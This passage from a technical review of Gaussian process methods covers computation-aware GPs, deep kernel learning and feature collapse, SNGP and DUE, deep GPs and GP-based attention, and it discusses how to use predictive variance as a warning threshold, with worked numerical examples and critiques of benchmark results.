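with u drawn from the variational distribution q(u). This reproduces the SVGP posterior, including its mistakes. At an inducing point the two copies of f cancel, leaving u, so the variance there is whatever q(u) says. In the example with one observation and one inducing point, it would still be 0.038 instead of 0.75. *Efficient Exploration in Binary and Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2021) describes the extension to non-Gaussian likelihoods, in which u is a sample of latent function values at the training inputs.

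### Counting unfinished computation as uncertainty

The update can also use an iterative solver, which approaches the solution of the N × N system one step at a time. *Bayesian Optimization with High-Dimensional Outputs* (2021) mentions later pathwise methods that do this. Stopping the solver early saves time but leaves an error that the posterior variance normally doesn't include. In *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes* (2022), Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues developed IterGP, a method that includes this error in the variance. Their 2024 follow-up uses the name computation-aware GP, or CaGP.

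The algorithm starts from the prior and repeats three steps:

1. Choose a direction s, which is a list of N weights, one for each observation.
2. Compute the weighted sum sᵀy and the product of K + σ²I with s.
3. Condition the current GP exactly on the value of that sum.

After i steps, with the directions as the columns of an N × i matrix S, the mean and function variance are

m(x) = k(x, X)S (Sᵀ(K + σ²I)S)⁻¹ Sᵀy

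v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X)S (Sᵀ(K + σ²I)S)⁻¹ Sᵀk(X, x)

The algorithm only has to invert an i × i matrix. Its general version takes order N²i time because each step multiplies the full kernel matrix by a vector, but it does not have to store that matrix.

Several familiar methods are special cases. If each direction selects one observation, the result is an exact GP on a subset of the data. Directions from the conjugate gradient method, a standard iterative solver, give the same mean as existing GP methods based on that solver. Directions of the form k(X, z), for inducing points z, give a counterpart to SVGP.

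We can compare this last case with SGPR using the earlier group of eight observations with one inducing point at the centre. By symmetry, the direction k(X, z) gives all eight observations the same weight, so the computation-aware GP uses only their sum.

| Input | SGPR | Computation-aware, one direction | Exact GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.004 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| At an observation | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
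| Far away | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The computation-aware GP does not have SGPR's overconfidence at the centre. At an inducing point, the two methods' variance formulas differ only in the middle matrix, which is Q + σ²I for SGPR and K + σ²I for the computation-aware GP, so the computation-aware GP includes the variance that SGPR leaves out.

### Why the variance cannot be too small

For fixed hyperparameters, the computation-aware variance is never below the exact variance at any input. The algorithm conditions on weighted sums of the N observations, while the exact posterior conditions on the observations themselves. The exact posterior is therefore based on at least as much information, and in a Gaussian model extra information cannot increase the variance. For the same reason, adding a direction cannot increase the computation-aware variance, which equals the exact variance after N linearly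 independent directions. Travis and Ray's result for eigenvector inducing variables follows from the same argument, but here the argument applies to any choice of directions.

A user who flags inputs above a variance threshold will therefore flag every input that an exact GP with the same hyperparameters would flag, though false alarms are still possible. In the table, the variance is wrongly higher at an observation than at the unmeasured centre. SGPR makes the same ordering error.

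The 2022 paper splits the variance into the exact variance, which it calls mathematical uncertainty, and a remainder called computational uncertainty,

k(x, X)[(K + σ²I)⁻¹ − S(Sᵀ(K + σ²I)S)⁻¹Sᵀ]k(X, x).

The remainder is large near data that the algorithm has not yet used and small where there are no data, because the prior is already close to the exact posterior there. Computing either part separately would require the inverse that the method avoids, so users see only the total variance. A high total can mean that a region lacks data or that the algorithm has not yet processed the data there. More computation would lower the variance only in the second case.

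Wenger and colleagues regard the extra variance as desirable. In their view, limited computation is as real a source of uncertainty as limited data, and the method should report what the user knows after the computation actually performed. This is reasonable for someone who has to act on the prediction now, but less helpful for someone deciding where to run the next experiment, because they might choose a region that already has plenty of measurements.

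Like an exact GP's variance, the computation-aware GP's variance can be interpreted as a worst-case error. At any input outside the training set, its total predictive variance equals the largest squared error of its mean over data-generating functions up to size 1. For a function of size 5, the largest possible error is five times the predictive standard deviation. But users rarely know the size of the true function, and if the kernel does not suit that function, the size can be enormous or infinite, in which case the bound is barely informative.

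### Learning the directions and the hyperparameters

The 2022 method took quadratic time and had no procedure for choosing hyperparameters. In 2024, Wenger and colleagues added a faster version and a training objective. They show that the leading eigenvectors of K are the directions that leave the least uncertainty, measured by entropy, about the function at the training inputs. These eigenvectors take too long to compute, so the faster version learns its directions instead. It divides the training set into i blocks, and each direction is a weighted sum of the observations in one block, which gives N weights to learn in total. The method still uses all N² kernel values, so the linear running time reported in the paper depends on parallel hardware.

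An obvious training objective is the marginal likelihood of the i weighted sums. It did badly in a synthetic test, where the model greatly overestimated the noise, because nothing in this objective rewards fitting the rest of the data. Wenger and colleagues therefore use an ELBO with the computation-aware posterior as the approximation:

ELBO = log p(y) − KL(computation-aware posterior ‖ exact posterior)

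This objective has the same structure as the SGPR bound, so it can also favour hyperparameters that make the exact posterior easier to approximate. With the sum of the eight observations as the only direction and the lengthscale fixed at its true value, the best noise variance under this objective is 1.48, compared with 1.54 for SGPR and a true value of 0.01. Learned directions can fit the observations better by adapting to them, but the objective still tends to favour too much noise, as SGPR's does. Any improvement over SGPR in the learned noise must therefore come from better directions, because the guarantee on the variance does not ensure it.

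### Benchmarks against SGPR and SVGP

Wenger and colleagues compared the methods on six standard regression datasets, with 512 directions for the computation-aware GP and 1,024 inducing points for SGPR and SVGP. The table shows the negative log-likelihood on test data, where lower is better. For SGPR and the computation-aware GP with learned directions, it shows the better result from two optimisers.

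| Dataset | Training cases | SVGP | SGPR | Computation-aware | Exact GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinsons | 5,288 | −2.858 | −3.245 | −3.449 | −3.645 |
| Bike | 15,642 | −2.256 | −3.017 | −2.438 | −3.472 |
| Protein | 41,157 | 0.851 | 0.844 | 0.829 | – |
| KEGGu | 57,248 | −0.710 | −0.712 | −0.694 | – |
| Road | 391,387 | 0.149 | – | −0.291 | – |
| Power | 1,844,352 | −2.104 | – | −2.103 | – |

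The computation-aware GP's largest improvement over SVGP was 0.59 nats per test case, on Parkinsons, followed by 0.44 on Road, which has only two inputs. The two methods tied on Power, and the differences on KEGGu were within one standard deviation. SGPR was clearly better on Bike, although all the approximations were far from the exact GP there. The computation-aware GP used half as many directions as the others had inducing points, and its running times on Road and Power were close to SVGP's.

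The gain on Road comes from a more accurate mean, with test RMSE falling from 0.277 to 0.159. If the variance had been constant and matched to these errors, the negative log-likelihood would have fallen from about 0.14 to −0.42, which is more than it actually fell. The likelihoods are therefore not evidence that the variance itself improved on this dataset.

The scores are also somewhat optimistic for every method, because the paper reports each one at the training epoch with the lowest average test score.

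The evidence on uncertainty is more limited and comes from a single dataset, Power. The paper plots the absolute difference between 95% and the actual coverage of 95% intervals during training, and the computation-aware GP ended closer to the target than SVGP. Wenger and colleagues suggest that this reflects SVGP's overconfidence and their own method's cautious variance, but the absolute difference does not show whether the intervals were too narrow or too wide.

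They also found that SVGP typically learned a higher noise level than the other methods and, on the larger datasets, often longer lengthscales. The computation-aware GP generally learned less noise than SVGP, so its total variance can rise more as inputs move away from the data. None of these experiments tested that rise on real data, because Wenger and colleagues split every dataset at random.

### Where the guarantee stops

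The guarantee is only that the variance is at least that of an exact GP with the same hyperparameters, so it can still be too small if those hyperparameters are wrong. In the earlier example with a true lengthscale of 1 and a fitted lengthscale of 3, the exact variance at distance 2 was 0.37 and the average squared error was 1.42. A computation-aware GP with the fitted lengthscale is only guaranteed a variance of at least 0.37 there.

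The method is also limited to regression with Gaussian noise, because other likelihoods do not allow exact conditioning on weighted sums of the observations. The 2024 paper leaves classification to future work. But it cites related methods from the same year that account for computational error in generalised linear models, which include logistic regression, and in Kalman filters, which track a changing state over time.

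Unlike SVGP, the computation-aware GP cannot train on small batches. It needs a larger GPU than SVGP for datasets with more than a million cases, and Wenger and colleagues moved from a 32-gigabyte GPU to an 80-gigabyte one for the Power dataset. Users must also choose the number of directions. With too few, the variance is still at least as large as the exact variance, but it can stay close to the prior level in regions full of data and so fail to distinguish explored inputs from unexplored ones.

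## Gaussian processes on features learned by neural networks

All the errors and guarantees so far depend on how the kernel measures distance between inputs. For images and text, distance between raw inputs is a poor measure of similarity. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels changes most of its pixel values but not its subject, and the questions "What's my balance?" and "How much money do I have?" have no words in common. Tuning the kernel does not solve this because most popular kernels can only adjust how smooth the function is, as Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk point out in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2021). A neural network can learn which inputs to treat as similar, so researchers often apply the GP to a network's features.

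### How a deep kernel works

Let h(x) be the vector of features that a network computes from x. A deep kernel is

k_deep(x, x′) = k(h(x), h(x′)),

where k is an ordinary kernel such as the squared exponential. All the earlier formulas still hold, with h(x) in place of x. Inducing points now lie in feature space, so there may be no image or sentence that the network would map to them.

The network's weights become hyperparameters of the kernel. On small datasets, users can choose them by maximising the exact marginal likelihood. On larger ones, stochastic variational deep kernel learning (SVDKL) fits an SVGP model to the features and maximises the ELBO jointly over the weights, the inducing points and q(u). Users can also train the network first and then freeze it. In each case, a prediction needs only one pass through the network, whereas an ensemble needs one pass for each member.

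### Feature collapse

The variance now depends on the distance between h(x) and the features of the training data. In the earlier example with one observation, a lengthscale of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, an unfamiliar image has a function variance of 1.00 if the network puts it 3 units from the observation in feature space. If the network puts it only 0.1 units away, the variance falls to 0.02, close to the 0.01 at the observation itself.

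Training does little to prevent a network from mapping unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones. Suppose each input has two coordinates, the target depends only on the first, and the second is close to 0 throughout the training data. A network with the single feature h(x) = x₁ can fit these data perfectly, but it maps (0, 100) and (0, 0) to the same feature, so a GP on that feature gives them the same variance. Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) call this feature collapse in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. An exact GP on the same features would also have this problem, so neither more inducing points nor computation-aware inference can correct it.

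As with the periodic kernel, the low variance is correct if the target ignores the second coordinate everywhere. The training data can't show whether it does, because they contain no examples where the second coordinate is large.

Feature collapse mainly affects inputs of ordinary size. Along a ray from the origin, the features of a ReLU network eventually change at a constant rate. Unless that rate is zero, they move ever further from the training features, and a GP with a decaying kernel returns to its prior variance. In most directions, a GP on ReLU features therefore avoids the growing confidence of a ReLU classifier far from the origin. But the network can still map a photograph of an unfamiliar animal to the middle of the features for dogs. Something similar may have happened with the car surrogate, whose function standard deviation fell slightly on notchbacks, though its inducing points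 could also explain the drop.

Training on the ELBO can make feature collapse worse. The bound penalises prior variance at the training inputs that the inducing points don't explain, which favours long lengthscales. A network can also reduce this penalty by moving training features closer together. If a ten-class network maps each class to a single point, ten inducing points represent the whole training set exactly.

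### Overfitting the marginal likelihood

Ordinary GPs have few hyperparameters, so maximising the marginal likelihood rarely overfits badly. A deep kernel can have thousands or millions of them. Ober and colleagues tested one on the same 200-point, one-dimensional dataset that Bauer and colleagues used. Their network had more than 5,000 parameters, with hidden layers of 100 and 50 ReLU units, and they used exact GP inference on its two output features.

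The resulting fit was jagged and extrapolated wildly outside the data, while a GP with a plain squared exponential kernel fitted smoothly. A network with the same feature extractor, trained to minimise squared error without a GP, also overfitted less than the deep kernel. Training was unstable, and runs from different starting weights produced very different fits. The learned kernel gave nearly every pair of inputs a correlation close to 1, so little of the prior variance can remain anywhere. If an input has a correlation of 0.99 with a function value that is known exactly, only 2% of its prior variance remains.

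Their explanation starts with the signal variance s². The matrix K + σ²I can be written as s²A, where A contains the correlations and the ratio of noise to signal variance. The log marginal likelihood is highest when s² = yᵀA⁻¹y/N, and its data-fit term is then exactly −N/2 for any kernel. For 200 points this is −100 nats, and the term settled near that value in their runs. Trained kernels can therefore differ in marginal likelihood only through the complexity penalty, which is smaller when the points are highly correlated. A flexible network can raise all the correlations, including those between barely related points.

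The inventors of deep kernel learning dispute this step. Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, substitute the best s² back into the log marginal likelihood, which gives

−N/2 − (N/2) log(yᵀA⁻¹y/N) − ½ log det A − (N/2) log 2π.

The second term still depends on how well the correlations fit the observations. They also point out that the original argument would apply to an ordinary squared exponential kernel, which could reduce the determinant with a very long lengthscale. In practice, such kernels do not learn extremely long lengthscales.

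An example with two observations shows the effect of the extra term. Suppose the noise variance is 1% of the signal variance, and the correlation between the two function values increases from 0 to 0.99. The expression above then rises by 2.3 nats if the observations are equal, and falls by 2.3 nats if they are equal in size but opposite in sign. Whether the marginal likelihood rewards high correlation therefore depends on the data.

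This corrects the explanation but doesn't refute the experiment. A single lengthscale cannot raise the correlations between 200 points without worsening the fit, but a network with 5,000 parameters has far more ways to do so. In the experiments, runs with lower correlations ended with a worse marginal likelihood. The reply contains no new experiments, and Wilson and colleagues agree that maximising the marginal likelihood can lead to overfitting. They recommend choosing the training method for each problem, for example by pretraining the network or freezing its weights. Ober and colleagues found that training on small random batches reduces the overfitting, and that averaging over the network's weights instead of choosing a single best set can avoid it.

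In *Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes*, Zakirov and Tkačik (2025) trained a feature extractor on 490 synthetic tasks derived from a theory of how the retina encodes images. They then froze it and fitted a linear layer and a GP to recordings from each of 86 mouse retinal neurons. The model predicted responses more accurately than a GP on the pixels and had a better negative log predictive density.

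Both models used a squared exponential kernel, so the GP alone cannot explain the gain. Versions with a randomised feature extractor or no extractor were also clearly less accurate, which suggests that the learned features explain it. The test images came from the same collection of natural scenes as the training images, so the scores do not show whether the variance rises on unfamiliar images.

### Limiting how far a network can shrink distances

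One remedy for feature collapse is to require that, for every pair of inputs,

a|x − x′| ≤ |h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ b|x − x′|,

with a and b both positive. The lower limit prevents the network from mapping different inputs to the same features. The upper limit keeps the features smooth, so that a small change in the input cannot move them far.

Residual networks make this easier to enforce. Each residual layer computes x + g(x), where g is a small network. If g never changes by more than c times the change in its input, with c below 1, the triangle inequality gives a = 1 − c and b = 1 + c for that layer. Spectral normalisation controls c by dividing a weight matrix by its largest singular value, the most it can stretch any vector. The user can then scale the matrix to the desired limit.

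The limits multiply from layer to layer. With c = 0.5 and ten residual layers, the network can shrink a distance by a factor of about 1,000 or stretch it by a factor of 58. The lower limit also cannot hold where the network reduces the number of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and no continuous function can map all such images to a few hundred features without giving some distinct images the same features.

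Even a perfectly enforced limit would preserve pixel distances between images, which D'Angelo and Henning found to be an unreliable guide to unfamiliarity on MNIST. If an unfamiliar image is closer to the training images than an ordinary test image is, it stays closer when both distances are preserved. The limit makes severe collapse less likely, but detecting unfamiliar images well still depends on what the network learns.

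### SNGP

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, combined this constraint with a GP output layer. They call the method SNGP, for spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process. For a classifier it works as follows:

1. During training, use spectral normalisation to limit how far the hidden layers can stretch distances.
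2. Pass the features h(x) through a fixed set of cosines with random frequencies, giving a vector φ(x).
3. Make each class score a weighted sum of these cosines, and train the weights together with the network.
4. Compute a covariance matrix C for the weights from the training data.
5. For a new input, compute the score and its variance φ(x)ᵀCφ(x), and reduce the confidence when the variance is high.

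The fourth step uses a Laplace approximation, which is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights with the same curvature as the log posterior there. With two classes,

C = (I + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ)⁻¹,

where pᵢ is the predicted probability of one class at training input xᵢ. This is the regression formula for random features, with pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) in place of 1/σ².

Liu and colleagues tested SNGP on image tasks with a Wide-ResNet and on language tasks with BERT, an early transformer language model. They report that it was competitive with deep ensembles in accuracy, calibration and detecting out-of-distribution inputs, and better than the other single-network methods. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting weights, so it needs several times the computation.

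SNGP risks variance starvation because it uses random Fourier features. The problem may be smaller in classification, because images of the same class often have similar features and so determine only a few directions in weight space.

The Laplace approximation makes the variance depend on the labels. Suppose a thousand training examples have the same feature vector, with φᵀφ = 1. If their labels are split evenly, p is 0.5 and the variance of the score is 0.004. If their labels are all the same, p is about 0.995 and the variance is 0.16, or 40 times as large. Part of this increase is justified, because we can infer from a thousand identical labels that the score is high, but not exactly how high. But a user who flags inputs with high variance may flag the middle of a well-covered class before an ambiguous region with the same amount of data.

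*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a longer paper on SNGP, describes the variance as proportional to distance from the training data in feature space. This can only be loosely true, because the kernel's variance is bounded and the cosine features don't measure distance exactly. The paper's stated goal is to add distance awareness with few changes to ordinary training, not to approximate the exact GP posterior. SNGP is therefore better judged by how well it detects inputs far from the training data than by how closely it approximates a GP.

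SNGP changes both the hidden layers and the output layer, so if it outperforms an ordinary network, that result doesn't show which change helped. Separating their effects requires testing a network with constrained hidden layers and an ordinary output layer, and one with unconstrained hidden layers and a GP output layer.

### DUE

Van Amersfoort and colleagues kept the constraint on the features but replaced the random cosines and the Laplace approximation with an SVGP model. Their method, DUE, learns the network, inducing points, q(u) and kernel parameters together by maximising the ELBO. Earlier deep kernel methods often needed a pretrained network, but DUE does not. The team reports that it takes no more computation than an ordinary softmax classifier. On a standard test with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, as the unfamiliar data, DUE did better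 than the other single-pass methods they compared.

DUE has the same variance errors as SVGP, but in feature space. If the network maps an unfamiliar image close to an inducing point that lies between two poorly covered classes, the image can therefore get far too little variance. Unlike SNGP's variance, DUE's variance returns to the prior level far from all inducing points, regardless of training set size.

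DUE and SNGP use the same kind of constraint, so comparing them on one trained network would mostly compare their GP approximations. Training each from scratch would also make their features differ, because their output layers send different gradients back into the network.

### Deep Gaussian processes

A deep GP learns features without an ordinary network. Each layer is a set of GPs whose outputs are the inputs to the next layer. The exact posterior is intractable, so each layer usually gets its own inducing points and variational distribution. Training maximises an ELBO, which is estimated using random samples of the hidden layers' outputs.

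Stacking Gaussian-process layers can make the predictive variance low even far from the training data. A first layer with a zero mean function returns to its prior there, so its samples scatter around zero. Zero may be close to the second layer's training inputs, in which case the second layer's variance is low for each sample. Most of the final variance then comes from how much the second layer's mean varies between samples. If that mean is nearly flat around zero, the final variance can be low too.

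*Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Gaussian Processes* (Van der Lende, Ferrao and Müller-Hof, 2025) compared a deep GP with a deep sigma point process (DSPP) and an ensemble of two to ten neural networks. The DSPP, developed by Jankowiak and colleagues, replaces random sampling with a small set of learned points. Like PPGPR, it trains on the predictive density, so it has the same difficulty separating noise from function variance.

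One dataset had 45,730 protein structures, each with nine inputs and a target between 0 and 21 ångströms. The other had 11,500 one-second brain recordings, each with 178 inputs, and the task was to recognise epileptic seizures. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between predicted confidence and observed frequency.

| Model | Protein: negative log-likelihood | Protein: calibration error | Protein: mean absolute error | Seizures: negative log-likelihood | Seizures: calibration error | Seizures: accuracy |
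|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep GP | 3.412 | 0.132 | 3.425 | 0.258 | 0.054 | 91.2% |
| DSPP | 2.985 | 0.026 | 4.016 | 0.091 | 0.035 | 96.9% |
| Ensemble | 3.387 | 0.112 | 5.525 | 0.073 | 0.040 | 97.6% |

The protein models were weak. Only the DSPP had a lower negative log-likelihood than 3.04 (log 21), the value for a model that ignores the inputs and spreads its probability evenly from 0 to 21.

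To simulate distribution shift, van der Lende and colleagues altered the test inputs in five ways: adding noise, setting values to zero, scaling all values up, swapping values between cases, and inserting outliers. They applied each change at several levels of severity, trained each model five times, and pooled the results for all five changes.

On the protein data, the ensemble's calibration error stayed near 0.11 at every level of shift. The deep GP had the highest error and the largest increase. The DSPP's error rose more gradually and was still the lowest at most levels. On the seizure data, all three models stayed fairly well calibrated, but the DSPP's accuracy fell more sharply than the ensemble's and its calibration error became more variable under strong shifts.

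For calibration, the protein results do not support the conclusion in the paper's abstract that ensembles are more robust. The ensemble's calibration error stayed stable as the inputs were corrupted, but it was about four times the DSPP's error before corruption. The ensemble also predicted poorly, so it may have been stable because it made little use of its inputs.

Pooling the five changes also hides the effect of distance. The inputs were standardised, so setting a value to zero replaces it with the training average. This removes information but can move the case towards the centre of the data, where a GP's variance is usually low. Scaling and outliers tend to move cases away from the data. Reporting function variance separately for each change would show whether it rises with distance.

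### Gaussian processes inside attention

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Their attention layers update each token with a weighted combination of vectors called values. The weights come from comparing the token's query vector with the key vectors of all the tokens. Chen and Li (2023), in *Calibrating Transformers via Sparse Gaussian Processes*, observed that if a kernel measures this similarity, the layer computes

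k(queries, keys) × values,

while the mean of an SVGP model is k(x, Z) × k(Z, Z)⁻¹m. The two match if the keys are the inducing points and the values are k(Z, Z)⁻¹m. Adding a covariance S then gives every attention output a variance by the usual three-part formula. A transformer with several of these layers is a kind of deep GP with deep kernels.

In self-attention with a symmetric kernel, the keys are the same as the queries. In the plain version of the method, every token therefore lies exactly on an inducing point, where the explained prior variance cancels k(x, x) and the function variance is the corresponding entry of S. That variance depends on the values the model has learned to give S, and no term automatically raises it for a sentence unlike the training data. To reduce computation, Chen and Li also developed a decoupled version, which uses separate sets of inducing points for the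 mean and the covariance.

They report better calibration and out-of-distribution detection on text, image and graph tasks, with accuracy competitive with standard transformers. Two later papers use this method as a baseline. *Revisiting Kernel Attention with Correlated Gaussian Process Representation* (2025) allows an asymmetric kernel, so queries and keys can differ as they do in ordinary attention. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) replaces the inducing points with random features to reduce computation, and argues that this can also make attention more effective.

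The 2026 paper compares its method with SNGP, Chen and Li's method and an ordinary output layer on six classification datasets, using the same transformer architecture and training procedure for each. The features can still differ between methods, because a transformer computes its features through attention. If GP attention improves a score, the improvement may come mostly from better features rather than from the variance. The paper tests distribution shift on CIFAR-10-C, which consists of corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, so this test measures robustness on familiar subjects more than recognition of unfamiliar ones.

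### A flow-based layer with a separate detector

Lin, Patane and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-Induced Diagonal Gaussian Processes*, put the GP on a network's weights instead of its outputs. A small matrix of inducing variables summarises the weights, and a normalising flow, an invertible network that reshapes a simple distribution, allows q(u) to be non-Gaussian. Their motivating example is a ResNet-18, a common image network, with an ordinary SVGP layer, whose scores for CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 images overlapped substantially. They attribute the overlap to the Gaussian q(u), but overlapping features could also explain it, since both datasets contain small photographs of everyday objects.

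Their method separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 and from SVHN, with an AUROC of 0.999 in each case. An earlier method with inducing weights scored 0.754 for CIFAR-10 and 0.806 for SVHN. BatchEnsemble, an ensemble whose members share most of their weights, scored 0.834 and 0.911.

The detector computes its score by multiplying a layer's features by the gradient of the loss, projecting the product onto the space spanned by the inducing matrix, and measuring what remains. Because this score is not the GP's variance, the high AUROC is no evidence that the flow improves the variance. Applying a similar projection to an ordinary network could show whether the GP contributes at all.

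The paper also includes a theorem that this score completely separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs if a projection residual is more than twice the approximation error. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that this condition holds, because the unfamiliar distribution is unknown during training. They support it with measured values of about 0.15 for the residual and 0.03 for the error, so in practice the guarantee depends on those measurements.

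### GP layers on language models

SNGP's tests on BERT were an early use of a GP layer on a language model. A more recent example is *SIKA-GP* (Zhao, Tuo and Tian, 2026), which reduces the computation enough to use many inducing points. It gives each feature its own one-dimensional GP and adds the GPs' outputs. Each GP has the kernel exp(−θ|x − x′|) and a fixed grid of M = 2^L + 1 inducing points. This kernel allows an exact change of basis in which all but two of the basis functions are zero outside a short interval. Only L + 2 of them are active for any input, so with 129 inducing points per feature, the model evaluates nine basis functions per feature.

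The variational distribution treats all the weights as independent, which can remove the warning for unfamiliar combinations of features. Suppose there are two features and the model has observations at (0, 0) and (1, 1), with a noise variance of 0.01. Each feature's function has prior variance 0.5, and its values at 0 and 1 are independent. For comparison, take an ordinary kernel with prior variance 1 that treats different feature vectors as independent. The function variances are:

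| Features | Ordinary kernel, exact | Additive kernel, exact | Additive kernel, independent functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), observed | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| (0, 1), new combination | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

An observation at (0, 0) determines the sum of two function values but not the individual values. As with the orthogonal inducing variables, the independent approximation ignores the negative correlation between the two values, so it treats the new combination as if it had been observed.

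Zhao and colleagues tested the method on CLINC150, a dataset of requests to a digital assistant. They trained on 150 kinds of request, using features from DistilBERT, a small language model, then mixed in requests that fit none of the 150. They ranked the requests by each model's predictive entropy, which is high when the predicted probability is spread over many classes. For comparison, they used the same kind of features with two other GP layers, SVDKL and their earlier additive method, DAK.

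| GP layer | AUROC, out-of-scope requests | Minutes per training epoch |
|---|---|---|
| SVDKL | 0.841 ± 0.009 | 9.35 |
| DAK | 0.849 ± 0.008 | 6.22 |
| SIKA-GP | 0.859 ± 0.008 | 3.41 |

The speedup is large, but the AUROC gains are about the size of the reported variation. All three models have a GP layer, so the comparison cannot show whether a GP layer detects out-of-scope requests better than an ordinary softmax layer on the same features. The entropy of an ordinary classifier's output would have been the natural baseline. The GP models' entropy also combines function variance with ambiguity between known classes.

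The image tests of SIKA-GP include an ordinary network only on data similar to the training data. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-34 had an accuracy of 75.3%, a calibration error of 8.7% and a negative log-likelihood of 1.03. With SIKA-GP trained from scratch, accuracy rose to 76.9% and calibration error fell to 4.3%, but the negative log-likelihood worsened to 1.25. Fine-tuning a pretrained network with the GP layer improved all three measures over the ResNet-34, to 76.6%, 3.5% and 0.94, though some of that improvement may come from the extra training.

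Increasing the number of inducing points per feature from five to 1,025 raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 94.56% to 94.78%, so most of the separation between classes appears to come from the network. A good approximation to the posterior might still matter for the variance on unfamiliar images, which accuracy does not measure.

If a GP layer were added to a reward model, which is a language model trained to score responses, it would also matter whether the variance used was that of a single score or of the difference between two scores. Reward models usually learn from comparisons, which show that one response is better than another but not how good either is. Suppose the scores of two responses are independent under the prior, each with variance 1. Even if comparisons determined the difference between the scores exactly, their sum would keep its prior variance of 2, so each score would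 still have a variance of 0.5. A threshold on the variance of a single score could therefore flag familiar responses, whereas the variance of the difference would correctly be zero.

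## Using the variance as a warning

A user can treat the variance as a warning by setting a limit and not relying on predictions whose variance exceeds it. In those cases, the user can withhold the prediction (abstain), pass the case to a person, or gather more data.

Suppose an error e in the function value costs w·e², and the alternative to acting on the model's mean, such as running a full simulation, costs c. If the model is right, acting on its mean costs w·v(x) on average, where v(x) is the function variance. The alternative is therefore cheaper whenever v(x) exceeds c/w. With w = 100 and c = 50, this limit is 0.5.

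The best alternative also depends on the noise variance σ². One new measurement at x lowers the function variance from v to vσ²/(v + σ²). If v is 0.9, it falls to 0.01 when σ² is 0.01, but only to 0.47 when σ² is 1. Asking a person helps only if that person's error is smaller than the model's, which can't be determined from the GP.

### Choosing a threshold

A variance of 0.5 is high if the prior variance is 1 and low if it is 100. Many users therefore need a relative measure, such as v(x)/k(x, x), the share of the prior variance that remains after conditioning on the data. For an exact GP, this ratio lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 means the data provide almost no information about f(x).

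With one observation, a squared exponential kernel, a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, the ratio of posterior to prior variance at a distance of d lengthscales is 1 − exp(−d²)/1.01. This ratio exceeds 0.5, and so triggers the warning, only when d is greater than about 0.83. If the fitted lengthscale is three times too long, the warning starts three times as far from the observation. The table gives distances in true lengthscales.

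| Threshold on the ratio | Silent zone, correct lengthscale | Silent zone, lengthscale three times too long | Average squared error at the edge of the wider zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 2.48 | 1.43 |
| 0.9 | 1.51 | 4.54 | 1.10 |

With the correct lengthscale, the average squared error at the edge of the silent zone equals the threshold. With the wrong lengthscale and a threshold of 0.5, the error there is nearly three times the threshold, which is worse than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. A stricter threshold shrinks the silent zone, but the error at its edge still doesn't match the threshold.

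The ratio does not work for every kernel. In the earlier linear-kernel example, the function variance and the prior variance both grow as x², so the ratio is 0.0099 everywhere and no sensible threshold would flag any input.

### False alarms and missed alarms

A variance threshold gives a false alarm when it flags a prediction that is accurate enough to use, and a missed alarm when it fails to flag one that is not. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed alarms. When inducing points cover the data poorly, the variance can be too high at one input and too low at another, and then no threshold avoids both mistakes.

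Held-out data from the training distribution cannot measure either kind of mistake in an unexplored region. If one input in 100,000 falls in such a region, a random test set of 10,000 cases has a 90% chance of containing none of them. A model with a function variance of 0.01 throughout the region then gets the same score as an otherwise identical model with a variance of 1 there. The region may matter much more in use than in the test, because a simulation can drift into it or a search can be designed to explore it.

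### Calling an expensive calculation

Molecular dynamics simulates a material by computing the force on every atom, moving the atoms a tiny step and repeating. Density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method, gives accurate forces but takes far too long for most simulations. Vandermause, Torrisi and colleagues (2019), in *On-the-Fly Active Learning of Interpretable Bayesian Force Fields for Atomistic Rare Events*, replaced most of the DFT calculations with a GP. Their program, FLARE, works as follows:

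1. The GP predicts every force component and its function standard deviation.
2. If all the standard deviations are below a chosen multiple of the fitted noise standard deviation, the simulation uses the predicted forces.
3. If any of them is above the limit, the program runs DFT, adds the most uncertain atoms' surroundings to the training set and refits the hyperparameters.

FLARE uses no inducing points. Its kernel compares only pairs and triples of atoms, so a small training set covers the possibilities well enough for exact inference.

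In one test, the program simulated 32 aluminium atoms for 10 picoseconds and melted the crystal halfway through. It made fewer than 50 DFT calls before the melting, a burst of calls immediately afterwards, and fewer than 100 in total. A one-nanosecond simulation of a crystal with one atom missing made no DFT calls after the first 400 picoseconds. It took 68.8 hours, and Vandermause and colleagues estimate that this was more than 300 times faster than running DFT at every step.

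The variance also helped to choose training data. On a five-element alloy, a GP trained on the most uncertain atoms in each structure had lower errors than one trained on randomly chosen atoms. The first GP, trained on atoms from 39 structures, had an error of 0.466 eV/Å on 149 test structures. Two neural networks trained on 400 structures had errors of 0.410 and 0.576 eV/Å.

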